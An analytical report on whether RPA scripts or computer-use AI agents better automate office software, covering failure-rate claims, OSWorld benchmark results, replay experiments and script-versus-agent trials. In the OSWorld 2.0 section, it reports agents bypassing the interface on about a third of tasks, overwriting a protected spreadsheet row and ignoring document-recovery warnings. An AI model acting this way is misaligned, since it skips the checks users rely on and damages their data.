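Articles about RPA often state that 30% to 50% of projects fail. The usual source is the 2016 EY paper, in which the firm reported seeing "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY did not give the number of projects, explain how it counted them or define failure. It said companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so it probably saw more failures than most. It also sold the kind of planning help the paper recommends. The claim covers only first projects, and EY blamed their failures on common management mistakes, not on the technology.

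The claim became firmer as people repeated it. *Get ready for robots*, Future of Work Hub's summary of the paper, opens by stating that 30% to 50% of initial projects fail, and includes EY's qualifier "as many as" only further down. Lakhani's *RPA* says that an EY report "found" the failure rate, as if EY had conducted a study. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same range to a 2017 report by Hindle, Lacity, Willcocks and Khan, which makes it look like an academic finding.

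A better estimate would need a list of every project that a group of organisations started. HUD's audit comes close to such a list for one agency. Excluding duplicates, HUD had planned or built at least 21 bots, and seven were in use. Its failure rate was therefore up to two thirds, although three finished bots might still have gone into service. HUD's programme was unusually weak, so its rate is a poor guide to other organisations' rates. The EY range is best treated as one consulting firm's impression of first attempts a decade ago.

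A popular cost figure has even weaker support. Process Excellence Network's *3 critical steps to make your RPA implementation a success* credits EY with the claim that training robots can cost over ten times as much as the robots themselves. The article promotes a white paper by Celonis, which sells software for analysing business processes. It does not name the EY publication, and the ratio does not appear in EY's 2016 paper. The article also credits EY with the claim that half of RPA projects fail through lack of adoption, which isn't in the 2016 paper either.

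Spending by the IRS's automation programme suggests that the ratio is not absurd. Of the $5.1 million the programme spent in 2019, about $312,000 went on hardware, software licences and related services. Everything else, mostly contractors, cost about 15 times as much. But this was a start-up year, and some of the contractors' bill was for licensing support, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. Neither measures maintenance. A company budgeting for repairs would do better to record its own developers' hours for a few months than to rely on a published figure.

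### Is RPA just a patch?

O2's IT department objected to RPA from the start. It already had a business process management system, software that coordinates a whole process by connecting to programs directly rather than through their screens. The IT staff saw robots as screen scraping, little better than the unsupported macros that employees wrote for themselves. More generally, Vu and colleagues argue that RPA automates repetitive tasks but does not coordinate a process from end to end, and that other tools are better where people need to take part or where APIs are available.

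Critics also worry that bots delay proper integration. When a bot copies data between two old programs, the people who used to do it stop complaining, and the company has less reason to connect the programs. If twenty bots depend on one program's screens, replacing that program also means rewriting or retiring the bots.

Defenders reply that RPA is cheap and quick to install, and O2 tested this. One team automated two processes with RPA in two weeks, and another automated two with the existing management system in three. Both teams automated SIM swaps. The difference in speed was small, but O2 projected much better returns from RPA. It expected RPA, applied to ten processes, to pay for itself in 10 months and earn nearly £1 million over three years. It expected the management system to take up to three years to pay for itself and to earn nothing over that period.

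Most of that gap came from labour costs. The management system needed IT developers, whereas the back office could build robots with staff reassigned from its process improvement team, and it treated the reassignment as having no effect on its budget. But those people could have been doing other useful work. The comparison therefore shows that RPA was cheaper for the back office, but is less convincing evidence that it was cheaper for O2 as a whole.

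The case for RPA is stronger where old systems have no practical connection. Xchanging's staff were moving data by hand between mainframes that didn't communicate, in a market with hundreds of separate firms. Blue Prism's marketing chief, Pat Geary, argued that RPA suits the "long tail" of processes too small to justify an IT project. Without RPA, staff would often have to keep doing this work by hand. However, O2's threshold of three full-time staff shows that many of these processes were too small for robots as well.

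RPA is not worthwhile when a simpler tool already does the job. HUD spent at least $104,811 on a bot to email grant recipients before officials decided it had no significant advantage over the Microsoft mail merge they were already using.

A temporary bot is still a good investment if it pays for itself in a year and the company replaces the old system after three. Being temporary becomes a problem if the bot is the reason the replacement takes ten years. Lacity and colleagues cover five years of RPA at O2 but do not report whether the robots postponed any replacement. O2's IT department eventually accepted the robots, and the company kept both kinds of software. It eliminated unnecessary work and simplified the rest before deciding what to automate.

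## How well do general agents operate software in tests?

The best computer-use agents now complete about 86% of short desktop tasks, roughly twice the mid-2025 figure, but fewer than half of tasks that take a person an hour or two. Both results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. A score is usually the share of tasks an agent completed on one attempt, but an accounts department needs the same job to succeed every night.

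### Short tasks: OSWorld-Verified

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024. Most evaluations use 361 of its tasks, and each task starts on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Linux. The agent receives an instruction, such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please". When it stops, a program checks only whether the resulting file or settings match what the task required. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by saying so.

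XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 problems in the OSWorld benchmark. Websites had changed their layout or blocked automated visitors, and some checks rejected correct answers. The lab also began running other developers' agents itself so that their scores would be comparable. The best single model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 43.9% of tasks with a limit of 50 steps and 41.4% with a limit of 100. The best system that added other software around its models reached 60.8%.

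Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the lab's verified results, shows how quickly single models improved after that:

| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

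The company H specialised its Holo3 model for computer use, and the others are general models. A system from Intelligence Indeed that could also run code reached 90.2% in July 2026. OpenAI's models also improved quickly. DevStyleR reports OpenAI's own figures of 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, and R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7%.

People scored about 72%, well below the best agents now, but that score probably understates how well experienced users would do. The people tested were college students, some of whom had probably never used programs such as the image editor GIMP. Someone who works in a spreadsheet every day would surely do better on the spreadsheet tasks. The students also did the original 2024 tasks, before XLANG Lab repaired them, so some of their failures were probably caused by faults in the tasks.

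### What the short tasks leave out

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task by hand. Most tasks need fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes, and only 5% need more than 50. Many are small parts of a job, such as adding page numbers to a document. The tasks mainly use free programs such as LibreOffice, whereas most offices have Microsoft Office and various business systems.

An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only terminal commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. Even a model without a special tool for running code can do this, because it can open a terminal on the screen. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install a package for editing spreadsheets. This is a sensible way to work, but a higher score may reflect better programming rather than better use of the graphical interface. An agent that has to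 enter invoices through a remote-desktop window can't replace the clicking with code in this way.

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found serious errors in about 10% of them. In one, the user complained that the spreadsheet cells were too big, and any smaller zoom level passed the check, even one too small to read. In another, the stored answer to a calculation was wrong. If XLANG Lab hasn't fixed most of these errors, scores in the high 80s are already close to the highest a perfect agent could get. Epoch AI also found many ambiguous instructions, and for some tasks the hardest part was working out what the user wanted.

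### Tasks that take an hour or more

XLANG Lab and its collaborators responded with a much harder benchmark, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent submits an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to read the company's policy, match receipts in an email account to charges on a bank statement, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should include. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask.

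A scoring program runs an average of about 27 checks on each task. An agent completes a task only if every check passes, and its partial score is the weighted share of checks that pass. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. Since each completed task scored 100%, the rest must have averaged about 43%. A partly correct expense claim may be less useful than none, because someone has to work out which parts are right.

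Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks in full and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 a task, compared with about $72 for Opus 4.8. Longer tasks were harder for every model. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models plotted completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

Agents rarely failed because they missed a button. In one purchase-order task, a team chat message overrides an earlier rule, and later messages change the budget and the vendor. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. In a visa application, weaker agents submitted the form without financial evidence, although they could have asked the user for it. Agents also lost track of details they had read hundreds of steps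 earlier. Less than 7% of their activity went to recovering from and repairing mistakes.

Some failures had more to do with agents' reliance on screenshots. On a hotel booking page, a pop-up keeps moving, so the agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot and misses, while a person can close the pop-up easily. Among tasks that people can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard.

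GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often worked around obstacles. They bypassed the visible interface on about a third of tasks, for instance by reading a web application's internal data through the browser. In a real company, bypassing the interface could skip the checks that a form makes before accepting an entry. One agent also repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

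### Scores since June 2026

The software vendor Steel.dev collects later results for OSWorld 2.0. The table gives the main ones. A dash means the list has no full-completion figure.

| Model | Partial score | Completed in full | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks |
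| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google, on a subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab and collaborators |

Progress has been fast. Most of these results were already on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) on 3 September, little more than two months after the benchmark's first results. Agents have also become quicker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation in which the model took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

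The order of the top models means little, though. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it published new scores for two older models. Tabbit reports these as 72.9% for Fable 5 and 75.4% for Opus 5. Steel.dev lists their scores from Anthropic's previous release as 66.1% and 70.6%. The new test conditions therefore seem to have added five to seven points without any change to the models. Subtracting that from Fable 5.1's 77.9% would put it about level with GPT-6 Astra.

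Steel.dev has no scores yet for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or for the Gemini 4 models after Argon. OpenAI promises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in vision and reasoning, which should help an agent that works from screenshots.

### Tests closer to office work

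*Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured scores of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Even the strongest models therefore fail nearly half of these workflows. A business workflow can run through APIs as well as screens, so these scores don't measure computer use alone.

MyPCBench gives agents 184 tasks on a desktop that already holds one fictional user's accounts and history. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first. It completed 62.0% of tasks perfectly and met 88.8% of individual requirements. The same model completed 83.4% of the short tasks in OSWorld and 20.6% of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Agents typically take about 30 steps on an OSWorld task, somewhat more on MyPCBench, and often hundreds on OSWorld 2.0. The model thus completed a smaller share of tasks on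 the benchmarks that take more steps. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the same pattern appears within OSWorld 2.0.

Another benchmark, WebStep, records where each attempt goes wrong. It has 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a shop and a housing site (Chung, Byun and colleagues, *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2026). Each task has one correct item, but in many tasks the site also contains near-copies that look identical in a list and differ only on their own pages, for example in the seller's name. A clerk faces the same problem when two suppliers have nearly the same name.

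An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 85.3% of the tasks. It identified the right item in 91.0% of them and, when it did, completed the final action 93.7% of the time. An agent based on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 82.7% but had different weaknesses. On a question-and-answer site, for instance, the Claude agent was 30 points better at moving between pages when the task required it, but about 7 points worse at opening items to inspect them. The gaps between agents widened as tasks required more searching, so a test of easy tasks would miss much of the difference.

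### A recording that matches the model

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta built an agent that never looks at the screen. For each task, it replays the clicks and keystrokes from one successful run by a leading model. The agent takes up about one megabyte.

| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
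| Blind replay of its successes | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and the phone-task benchmark MobileWorld restore exactly the same starting state before every attempt. DigiWorld, a benchmark with 15 phone apps, was built to avoid this and can change the data, visual theme and opening screen between attempts. On DigiWorld, a replay agent, which repeats recorded actions, succeeded only on simple tasks such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

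The replay agent's success on an unchanging benchmark follows from simple probability. Suppose the model succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the researchers let it try *k* times.

1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ.
2. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ. In that case, the researchers have a recording.
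3. The computer starts in the same state and responds to each click in the same way, so the recording succeeds again.
4. If every attempt failed, there is no recording and the replay agent fails too.

The replay agent's chance of passing the task is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of the original model's *k* attempts succeeds. Averaged over all tasks, the replay agent's expected score equals the model's pass@k. A model that solves a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three tries, and from then on the recording solves it every time. With enough attempts, the replay agent would pass every task that the model has any chance of solving.

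Such a recording is a bare RPA script. Unlike the invoice bots that companies use, it has no selectors, no rules for different cases and no way to read a new row from a spreadsheet, but it still performed as well as the model that produced it. If nothing changes between runs, the difficult part is finding the right sequence of actions once, and a company gains nothing by paying to have a model find it again for each run.

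The drop to 6.9% is not a fair measure of RPA, however, because D'Oro and colleagues did not test a properly built script. Such a script would take its data from the spreadsheet and find fields by their selectors, so a new colour scheme or another customer's records need not break it. The replay result does mean that you can't tell from an OSWorld score whether an agent understands the screen or has already seen the answer, but it doesn't mean that leading models have memorised OSWorld.

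### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers sometimes report pass@k as if it measured an agent's ability. D'Oro and colleagues argue that this makes sense for writing code, where a programmer can generate ten versions and keep the one that works. It makes little sense for operating software, because every attempt changes something. An agent that needs three tries to enter an invoice may leave two wrong entries in the accounts.

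For repeated work, pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, is the more useful measure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass^k equals *p*ᵏ. An agent with an 85% success rate therefore has a 0.85⁸, or about 27%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is above 99.9%.

But a benchmark score of 85% is an average over many tasks, and the same average can come from very different agents:

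| How the agent averages 85% | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It succeeds 85% of the time on every task | over 99.9% | 27% |
| It always succeeds on 70% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest | 99.9% | 70% |
| It always succeeds on 85% of tasks and never on the rest | 85% | 85% |

The agent in the last row is by far the easiest to use in practice. A company could test it a few times on each job, assign it the jobs it can do, and leave the rest to people. The agent in the top row would sometimes fail at every job.

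The little evidence there is comes closer to the last row. D'Oro and colleagues planned 20 attempts at each DigiWorld configuration, which is one exact combination of task, data, theme and opening screen. The agents succeeded every time in about 32% of configurations and failed every time in about 68%, so almost none had mixed results.

This consistency applies only to repeats under identical conditions. Changing a single feature, such as the data or the theme, shifted an agent's success rate by 9 to 21 percentage points on average. An agent that enters the same test invoice correctly 20 times could therefore fail on the next supplier's invoice.

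Repeated runs of whole benchmarks are less informative. Most of the OSWorld-Verified results that Yutori lists come from a single run. An exception is Agent S3 with GPT-5, which averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it had had a 62.6% chance of success on every task, the standard deviation would have been about 2.5 points. The smaller spread suggests that it passed or failed many tasks consistently, though ten runs are too few to be sure. When Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and chose one, its score rose to 69.9%, but it is rarely possible to do this in an accounting system.

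### Which differences predict success at work

Neither *OSWORLD 2.0* nor D'Oro and colleagues compare benchmark scores with results in real offices, so the link to work is a matter of judgement. It is possible, however, to check how well the short benchmark predicts results on the long one. Several models have scores on both. The table is limited to six that the researchers behind *OSWORLD 2.0* tested themselves, because later scores come from differing test conditions:

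| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | OSWorld 2.0, completed in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 22.1% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 41.5% | 8.3% |

The two of these six models that scored highest on short tasks also did best on long ones. Among the other four, short-task scores did not predict long-task scores. Sonnet 4.6 came last on OSWorld-Verified, but its partial score on the long tasks was nearly twice that of the three models above it. Qwen ran without its thinking mode, which may explain part of its low score.

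The rise from 44% to 86% on OSWorld-Verified is therefore good evidence that agents have become better at operating software, but a difference of two or three points between two current models is too small to act on. For example, Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks, and each model ran only once. R&D World reports Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5 as 85.0%, a point below XLANG Lab's.

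Test conditions can matter more than the choice of model. According to Yutori, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% on OSWorld 2.0 with a limit of 150 steps, and Opus 4.7 had 20.3%. With a limit of 500 steps, GPT-5.5 had 49.5% and Opus 4.7 had 49.1%. A company that buys an agent based on a test score should check whether its own set-up would allow as many steps as the test did.

Steel.dev ranks agents on long tasks by partial score because it separates them better than full completion does. Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 differ in full completion by about four tasks out of 108, which could easily be luck. Epoch AI charts full completion, which is closer to what an employer pays for. An agent that completes 41.7% of long tasks may still save time if someone can check its work quickly, but it can't run unattended.

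The best predictor of an agent's performance at a company would be how often it fully completes tasks in the company's own programs over repeated attempts, with different data each time. The trial should also record how the agent fails, which benchmark scores generally leave out. An agent that stops and reports a missing receipt fails the task, and so does one that submits the claim with the wrong amount. At work, a clerk can handle the missing receipt as an exception, but nothing alerts anyone to the wrong amount.

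## Which does better when a script and an agent do the same task?

In every direct comparison so far, the script ran 2 to 13 times faster than the agent and was usually about as reliable or more so. The agent took far less time to set up. None of the comparisons tested both a professionally built script and an agent on a changed interface, where the usual argument is that agents cope better.

### Three practice exercises

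Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, gave UiPath and Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, the same three tasks from a practice website for RPA developers. The first is to copy employees' details from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields change places every round. The second is to pick a company from a drop-down menu, watch its fictional share price and alert the user when the price falls below $70. The third is to read four invoices, shown as images, and write their numbers, dates, companies and totals to a file.

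| Job | Script succeeded | Agent succeeded | Script's time | Agent's time | Time to build script | Time to write prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 139.8 s | – | about 40 min | – |
| Share price | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 53.9 s | 109.8 s | about 38 min | about 10 min |
| Invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 202.8 s | about 240 min | about 15 min |

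The web form result is weak evidence against agents. The agent's application froze after several actions, and refreshing it meant starting again from the first prompt, so there was only one run. Before the freeze, the agent had found the right fields despite the moving layout. UiPath also handled the moving layout, presumably because its selectors did not depend on the fields' positions.

On the invoices, the agent sometimes opened LibreOffice for no reason, which usually ruined the run. Four failures in ten would be too many for an accounts department, but ten runs are too few to measure the difference well. If the script and the agent were equally reliable, all four failures would come from just one of them about 9% of the time (p = 0.087), so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Pooling the share-price and invoice runs gives the agent five failures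 in 20 and the script none, which lowers that probability to just under 5%. The script's perfect record on the invoices is also weak evidence of reliability, because a script that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure.

The build times overstate the agent's advantage because Průcha and colleagues stopped timing at the first successful run. The agent's prompt took 15 minutes to write and worked six times in ten, while the script took four hours and worked every time. They also built each automation only once. The developer of the invoice script spent about an hour learning the text-recognition software and another hour correcting a formatting mistake, whereas following video tutorials for the whole exercise takes about an hour. Still, a 15-minute prompt is much faster to build than even a one-hour script.

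The agent often froze when given short instructions, so the researchers wrote out the steps. For the invoices, they also asked Claude to improve the prompt. Each invoice run cost about $0.28, or 7 cents an invoice. Sonnet 4 is an old model that scores about half as high as the current best on short desktop tasks, so a newer one would probably fail less often.

### Real reports from a laboratory portal

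Schulz and colleagues compared a script and an agent on real work, the Brazilian doctor's search for mammography and ultrasound reports. They wrote the script with Playwright, a browser-automation library, and built the agent on browser-use, a library that lets a language model control a browser. Both systems processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The first three rows of the table give totals for both rounds.

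| | Script | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions to download or skip an exam | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Change in accuracy between rounds | 0.44 points | 3.51 points |

At these speeds, one round takes the script about 18 minutes and the agent about four hours. The difference matters little for an overnight job, but it would matter a lot to a doctor with a patient in the room.

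The agent made most of its errors in the first round. The published percentages imply 12 errors in 228 decisions there and 4 in the second round. The script made 3 errors in one round and 2 in the other. A clinic that had run only the second round would have found the two systems nearly equal. All five missed reports occurred in the first round, and Schulz and colleagues did not establish why.

The script made errors because it sometimes picked the wrong part of the page or tried to read a part that was still loading. Correcting the code stopped these errors. A developer can trace a script's mistake to a line of code and remove it for good, an advantage that an accuracy score doesn't capture.

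Schulz and colleagues also report a "complete download rate" of 100% for both systems, meaning that each collected every expected report for all 65 patients registered with the laboratory. They conclude that the two were equally reliable. This conflicts with the five missing reports, since at least one patient's set must have been incomplete in the first round. The 100% would be correct if reports collected in the second round counted towards completeness, but the paper doesn't state such a rule. The number of missing reports is a better measure of reliability, because a doctor who believes a patient's set is complete won't look for the rest, and a missed mammogram could easily go unnoticed.

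The agent was also partly a script. The model found the patient and opened each exam, but hand-written code recognised unwanted documents, checked for duplicates and saved the PDFs. The prompt instructed the model not to extract reports itself. The agent would probably have done worse without that code and better with a stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, though each call to a stronger model would have cost more.

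This experiment provides no evidence on two of the main arguments for agents, that they save development work and that they cope better with redesigns. Schulz and colleagues don't give build times, and the portal's layout stayed the same throughout.

### When a model writes the script

The agent's advantage in build time may not last, because models can now write scripts too. In several 2026 experiments, an agent did a task a few times, and a model then turned the recorded steps into a program that ran on new inputs with few or no further calls to the model.

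In *AutoRPA*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 types of phone task. The table gives their results with GPT-5. Tokens are the units of text and image data that model providers charge for.

| Method | Tasks completed | Time per task | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 74.1% | 8.57 min | 142,500 |
| Script | 70.7% | 2.72 min | 6,200 |
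| Script if it had passed its checks, otherwise agent | 75.9% | 4.35 min | 30,600 |

The benchmark tests each type of task once, so the script trailed the agent by only four tasks. The script was three times as fast and used about 4% as many tokens as the agent. These scripts are more flexible than ordinary RPA because they can use a model to find the right button when a stored description matches several.

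In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave scripts and agents the same 180 inputs, such as the details of a new contact. They used three 2026 models, GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash, none of which is among today's leading models. The scripts succeeded 178 times and the agents 157 times.

Nearly all of that gap came from two of the six combinations of task and model. When GLM had to add calendar events, the agent succeeded in 14 of 30 runs and the script in all 30. When DeepSeek had to delete notes, the agent succeeded in 23 of 30 and the script in 29. In the other four combinations, the agents succeeded in all 120 runs and the scripts in 119. So the scripts helped most where the agent was unreliable. The same effect let D'Oro and colleagues' blind recordings match the model that made them.

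The comparison includes only tasks for which a working script existed, which favours scripts. Ming and colleagues made 20 first attempts to produce a working script, across phone, desktop and web tasks, and nine failed. None of the three models produced a usable script for saving a marker in a map application. An experienced RPA developer might well have written one, but a company that relied on these models to write its scripts would still have needed the agent, or a person, for many jobs.

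*PreAct* (Li, 2026) combines the two methods through run caching, which saves a successful agent run as ordinary code, replays it, and calls the model again only when the code fails. Replays were 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent. However, a saved program could reach its last step without completing the task, for example by pressing Save on a contact form with an empty name field. PreAct therefore keeps a new program only if it passes an independent check of the result. Without this check, faulty programs accumulated and repeated runs got worse.

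### Which copes better with a changed interface?

The usual advice is to use scripts where the interface is stable and agents where it changes. Microsoft, which sells both, gives customers this advice in *Computer using agents now deliver more secure UI automation*. It is a sensible default, but the experiments support only part of it.

Ming and colleagues changed the phone's interface and reran scripts written by three models. Changes in appearance caused few failures. With larger or smaller text, a different display density, a dark theme or the phone set to French, the scripts from two of the models never failed on inputs they had handled before, and those from the third failed 10% of the time. Interruptions caused far more failures. A notification, a low-battery warning, a permission dialog or an update prompt made the scripts fail in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

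A professional developer would have written rules for at least some of those dialogs, so a good RPA script would probably have failed less often. The failures that raised no error are more worrying, and they made up between 13% and 42% of all failures in these tests, depending on the model. One script for adding contacts had worked in all 30 earlier runs, then failed five times out of five on a rebuilt copy of the simulated phone. The on-screen keyboard had stayed open and hidden the phone-number field, so the script typed the number into the field for the number's label and carried on.

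Ming and colleagues did not test agents on the same changes, so the nearest evidence comes from *D-GARA* (2025), one of the two benchmarks from which they adapted the changes. Interruptions cut agents' success rates by more than 17.5% on average. One small agent, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, dropped from 60% to 27%, while larger general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were less affected. Agents therefore seem to handle unexpected dialogs much better than simple scripts, but the two studies used different tasks and the agents are now old, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

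Chen and colleagues found a smaller sign of the same advantage on simple web tasks. Their scripts did well in almost every category, but in the one with several page layouts, some passed their checks and then failed on test pages.

Some agents are more robust than others. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual disturbances reduced the success of Claude's computer-use agent by 6.6% and that of Browser-Use by 41.4%. Schulz and colleagues built their agent on Browser-Use, which reads the page's structure as well as screenshots. Their agent might also have struggled if the laboratory had redesigned its portal between the two rounds.

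Better engineering can keep saved runs working after some changes. In *EchoPath*, Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' runs at one screen resolution and replayed them at another. Their system compares a saved picture of each button with the new screen to correct where it clicks. It completed tasks about as reliably as an agent that had notes from the earlier run, and reduced the median time by about 60%.

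A software update is harder to handle than a new screen resolution. *REBASE* (2026) tested agents that used steps saved from an older version of an application. In 62.2% of executions, a step that the update had broken still ran. It found an element with the right type and label, but clicking it led to the wrong screen, and the agent typically noticed three steps late. Agents with outdated steps did 10.1 percentage points worse than agents with no saved steps. A script that relies on selectors can fail in the same way.

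### What a decisive test would look like

The two comparisons with hand-written scripts used old or small models, and the 2026 experiments mostly used short tasks and model-written scripts. A decisive test would compare an experienced RPA developer's script with a leading current agent on the same job, in a copy of a real business system, for several months. It should also include a system that runs the script and calls the agent when the script fails, since Chen and colleagues got their best results from that combination.

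**The builders would log their hours.** Every team would start from the same written description of the job, including rules such as when an invoice needs a second approval. The agent's team could write its own tools, as Schulz and colleagues did, but would have to log that time. Both teams would also log the hours they spent on later repairs and on handling exceptions. Průcha and colleagues' build times are hard to interpret because they ended at the first success. Build time should instead be counted until each system reaches the same level of reliability.

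**Each system would process thousands of items.** If a system makes no errors in *n* independent items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Thirty error-free items are therefore compatible with an error rate of 10%. Showing that a system gets fewer than one invoice in a thousand wrong takes about 3,000 error-free items. Distinguishing two accuracy rates as close as those Schulz and colleagues reported takes roughly 600 items per system, even if the items are independent.

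The items should also arrive in long batches, because doing one item correctly is much easier than finishing a whole batch. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive jobs, GPT-5.4 finished only 11.53% of the jobs, while people finished 82.62%. A UiPath agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 finished 0.56%. Unfortunately, the benchmark didn't include scripts, even though repetitive work is what they do best.

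**The interface would change without warning.** *OpenApps* (2025) shows how to vary an interface systematically. One model's average success ranged from 4% to 63% across versions of the same applications, and tests on a single version overstated how reliable agents were. The test should use changes from the release history of real software, such as a moved button, a renamed field, a new compulsory field or an extra dialog. Some weeks should have no changes, so that the test doesn't exaggerate how often interfaces change.

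The comparison should let the developer repair the script when a change breaks it, since companies would fix a bot after a button moved, not abandon it. The hours spent on repairs and the invoices delayed in the meantime therefore matter more than the number of breaks. An agent that keeps working after the change saves those hours only if it still enters the right data.

**The judges would check the accounts directly.** *LegacyWorld* (2026) scores whether the agent completed the job separately from whether it left the system's data in an acceptable state. The judges would do the same, comparing every record with a known correct answer so that errors that triggered no warning also count.

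The answer could easily differ between jobs. If the supplier form changes twice a year and a developer can fix the script in an afternoon, an agent would have little to offer, even if it never made a mistake. But a clerk who enters invoices into forty customers' portals, each redesigned on its own schedule, would need forty scripts. An agent that took ten times as long per invoice could still be the better choice for that job, provided its silent errors were as rare as the scripts'.

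## How much must an agent be trained for a particular application?

Training in simulated software makes agents better at tasks they weren't trained on, so a model probably doesn't need training on every program it will use. This matters for a clerk who uses forty supplier portals, because an agent saves the clerk work only if it can use a portal it wasn't trained on. But training is a poor way to teach an agent rules that only one company follows.

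Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that an agent trained only on general software was unlikely to manage complex enterprise software without help. Their example was SAP, a business-management system that each company sets up with its own screens, workflows and data. They expected focused start-ups, rather than model developers, to solve this problem. Their firm invests in start-ups, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

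The opposing view is that each new general model overtakes the specialised ones, so money spent on specialised training is soon wasted. "Specialised" can mean trained for computer use in general or for one application, and most of the 2026 evidence concerns computer use in general.

### Imitation, application data and practice

Developers usually start with imitation, recording people or scripts doing tasks and training the model to predict the next click from the instruction and the screen. This works well for short tasks, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), but errors compound in long ones. Most recordings show tasks being done correctly, so a model that opens the wrong supplier's page has few examples of what to do from there and is more likely to make another mistake. Even without that effect, a model that picks the right action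 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would finish only 37% of 100-step tasks.

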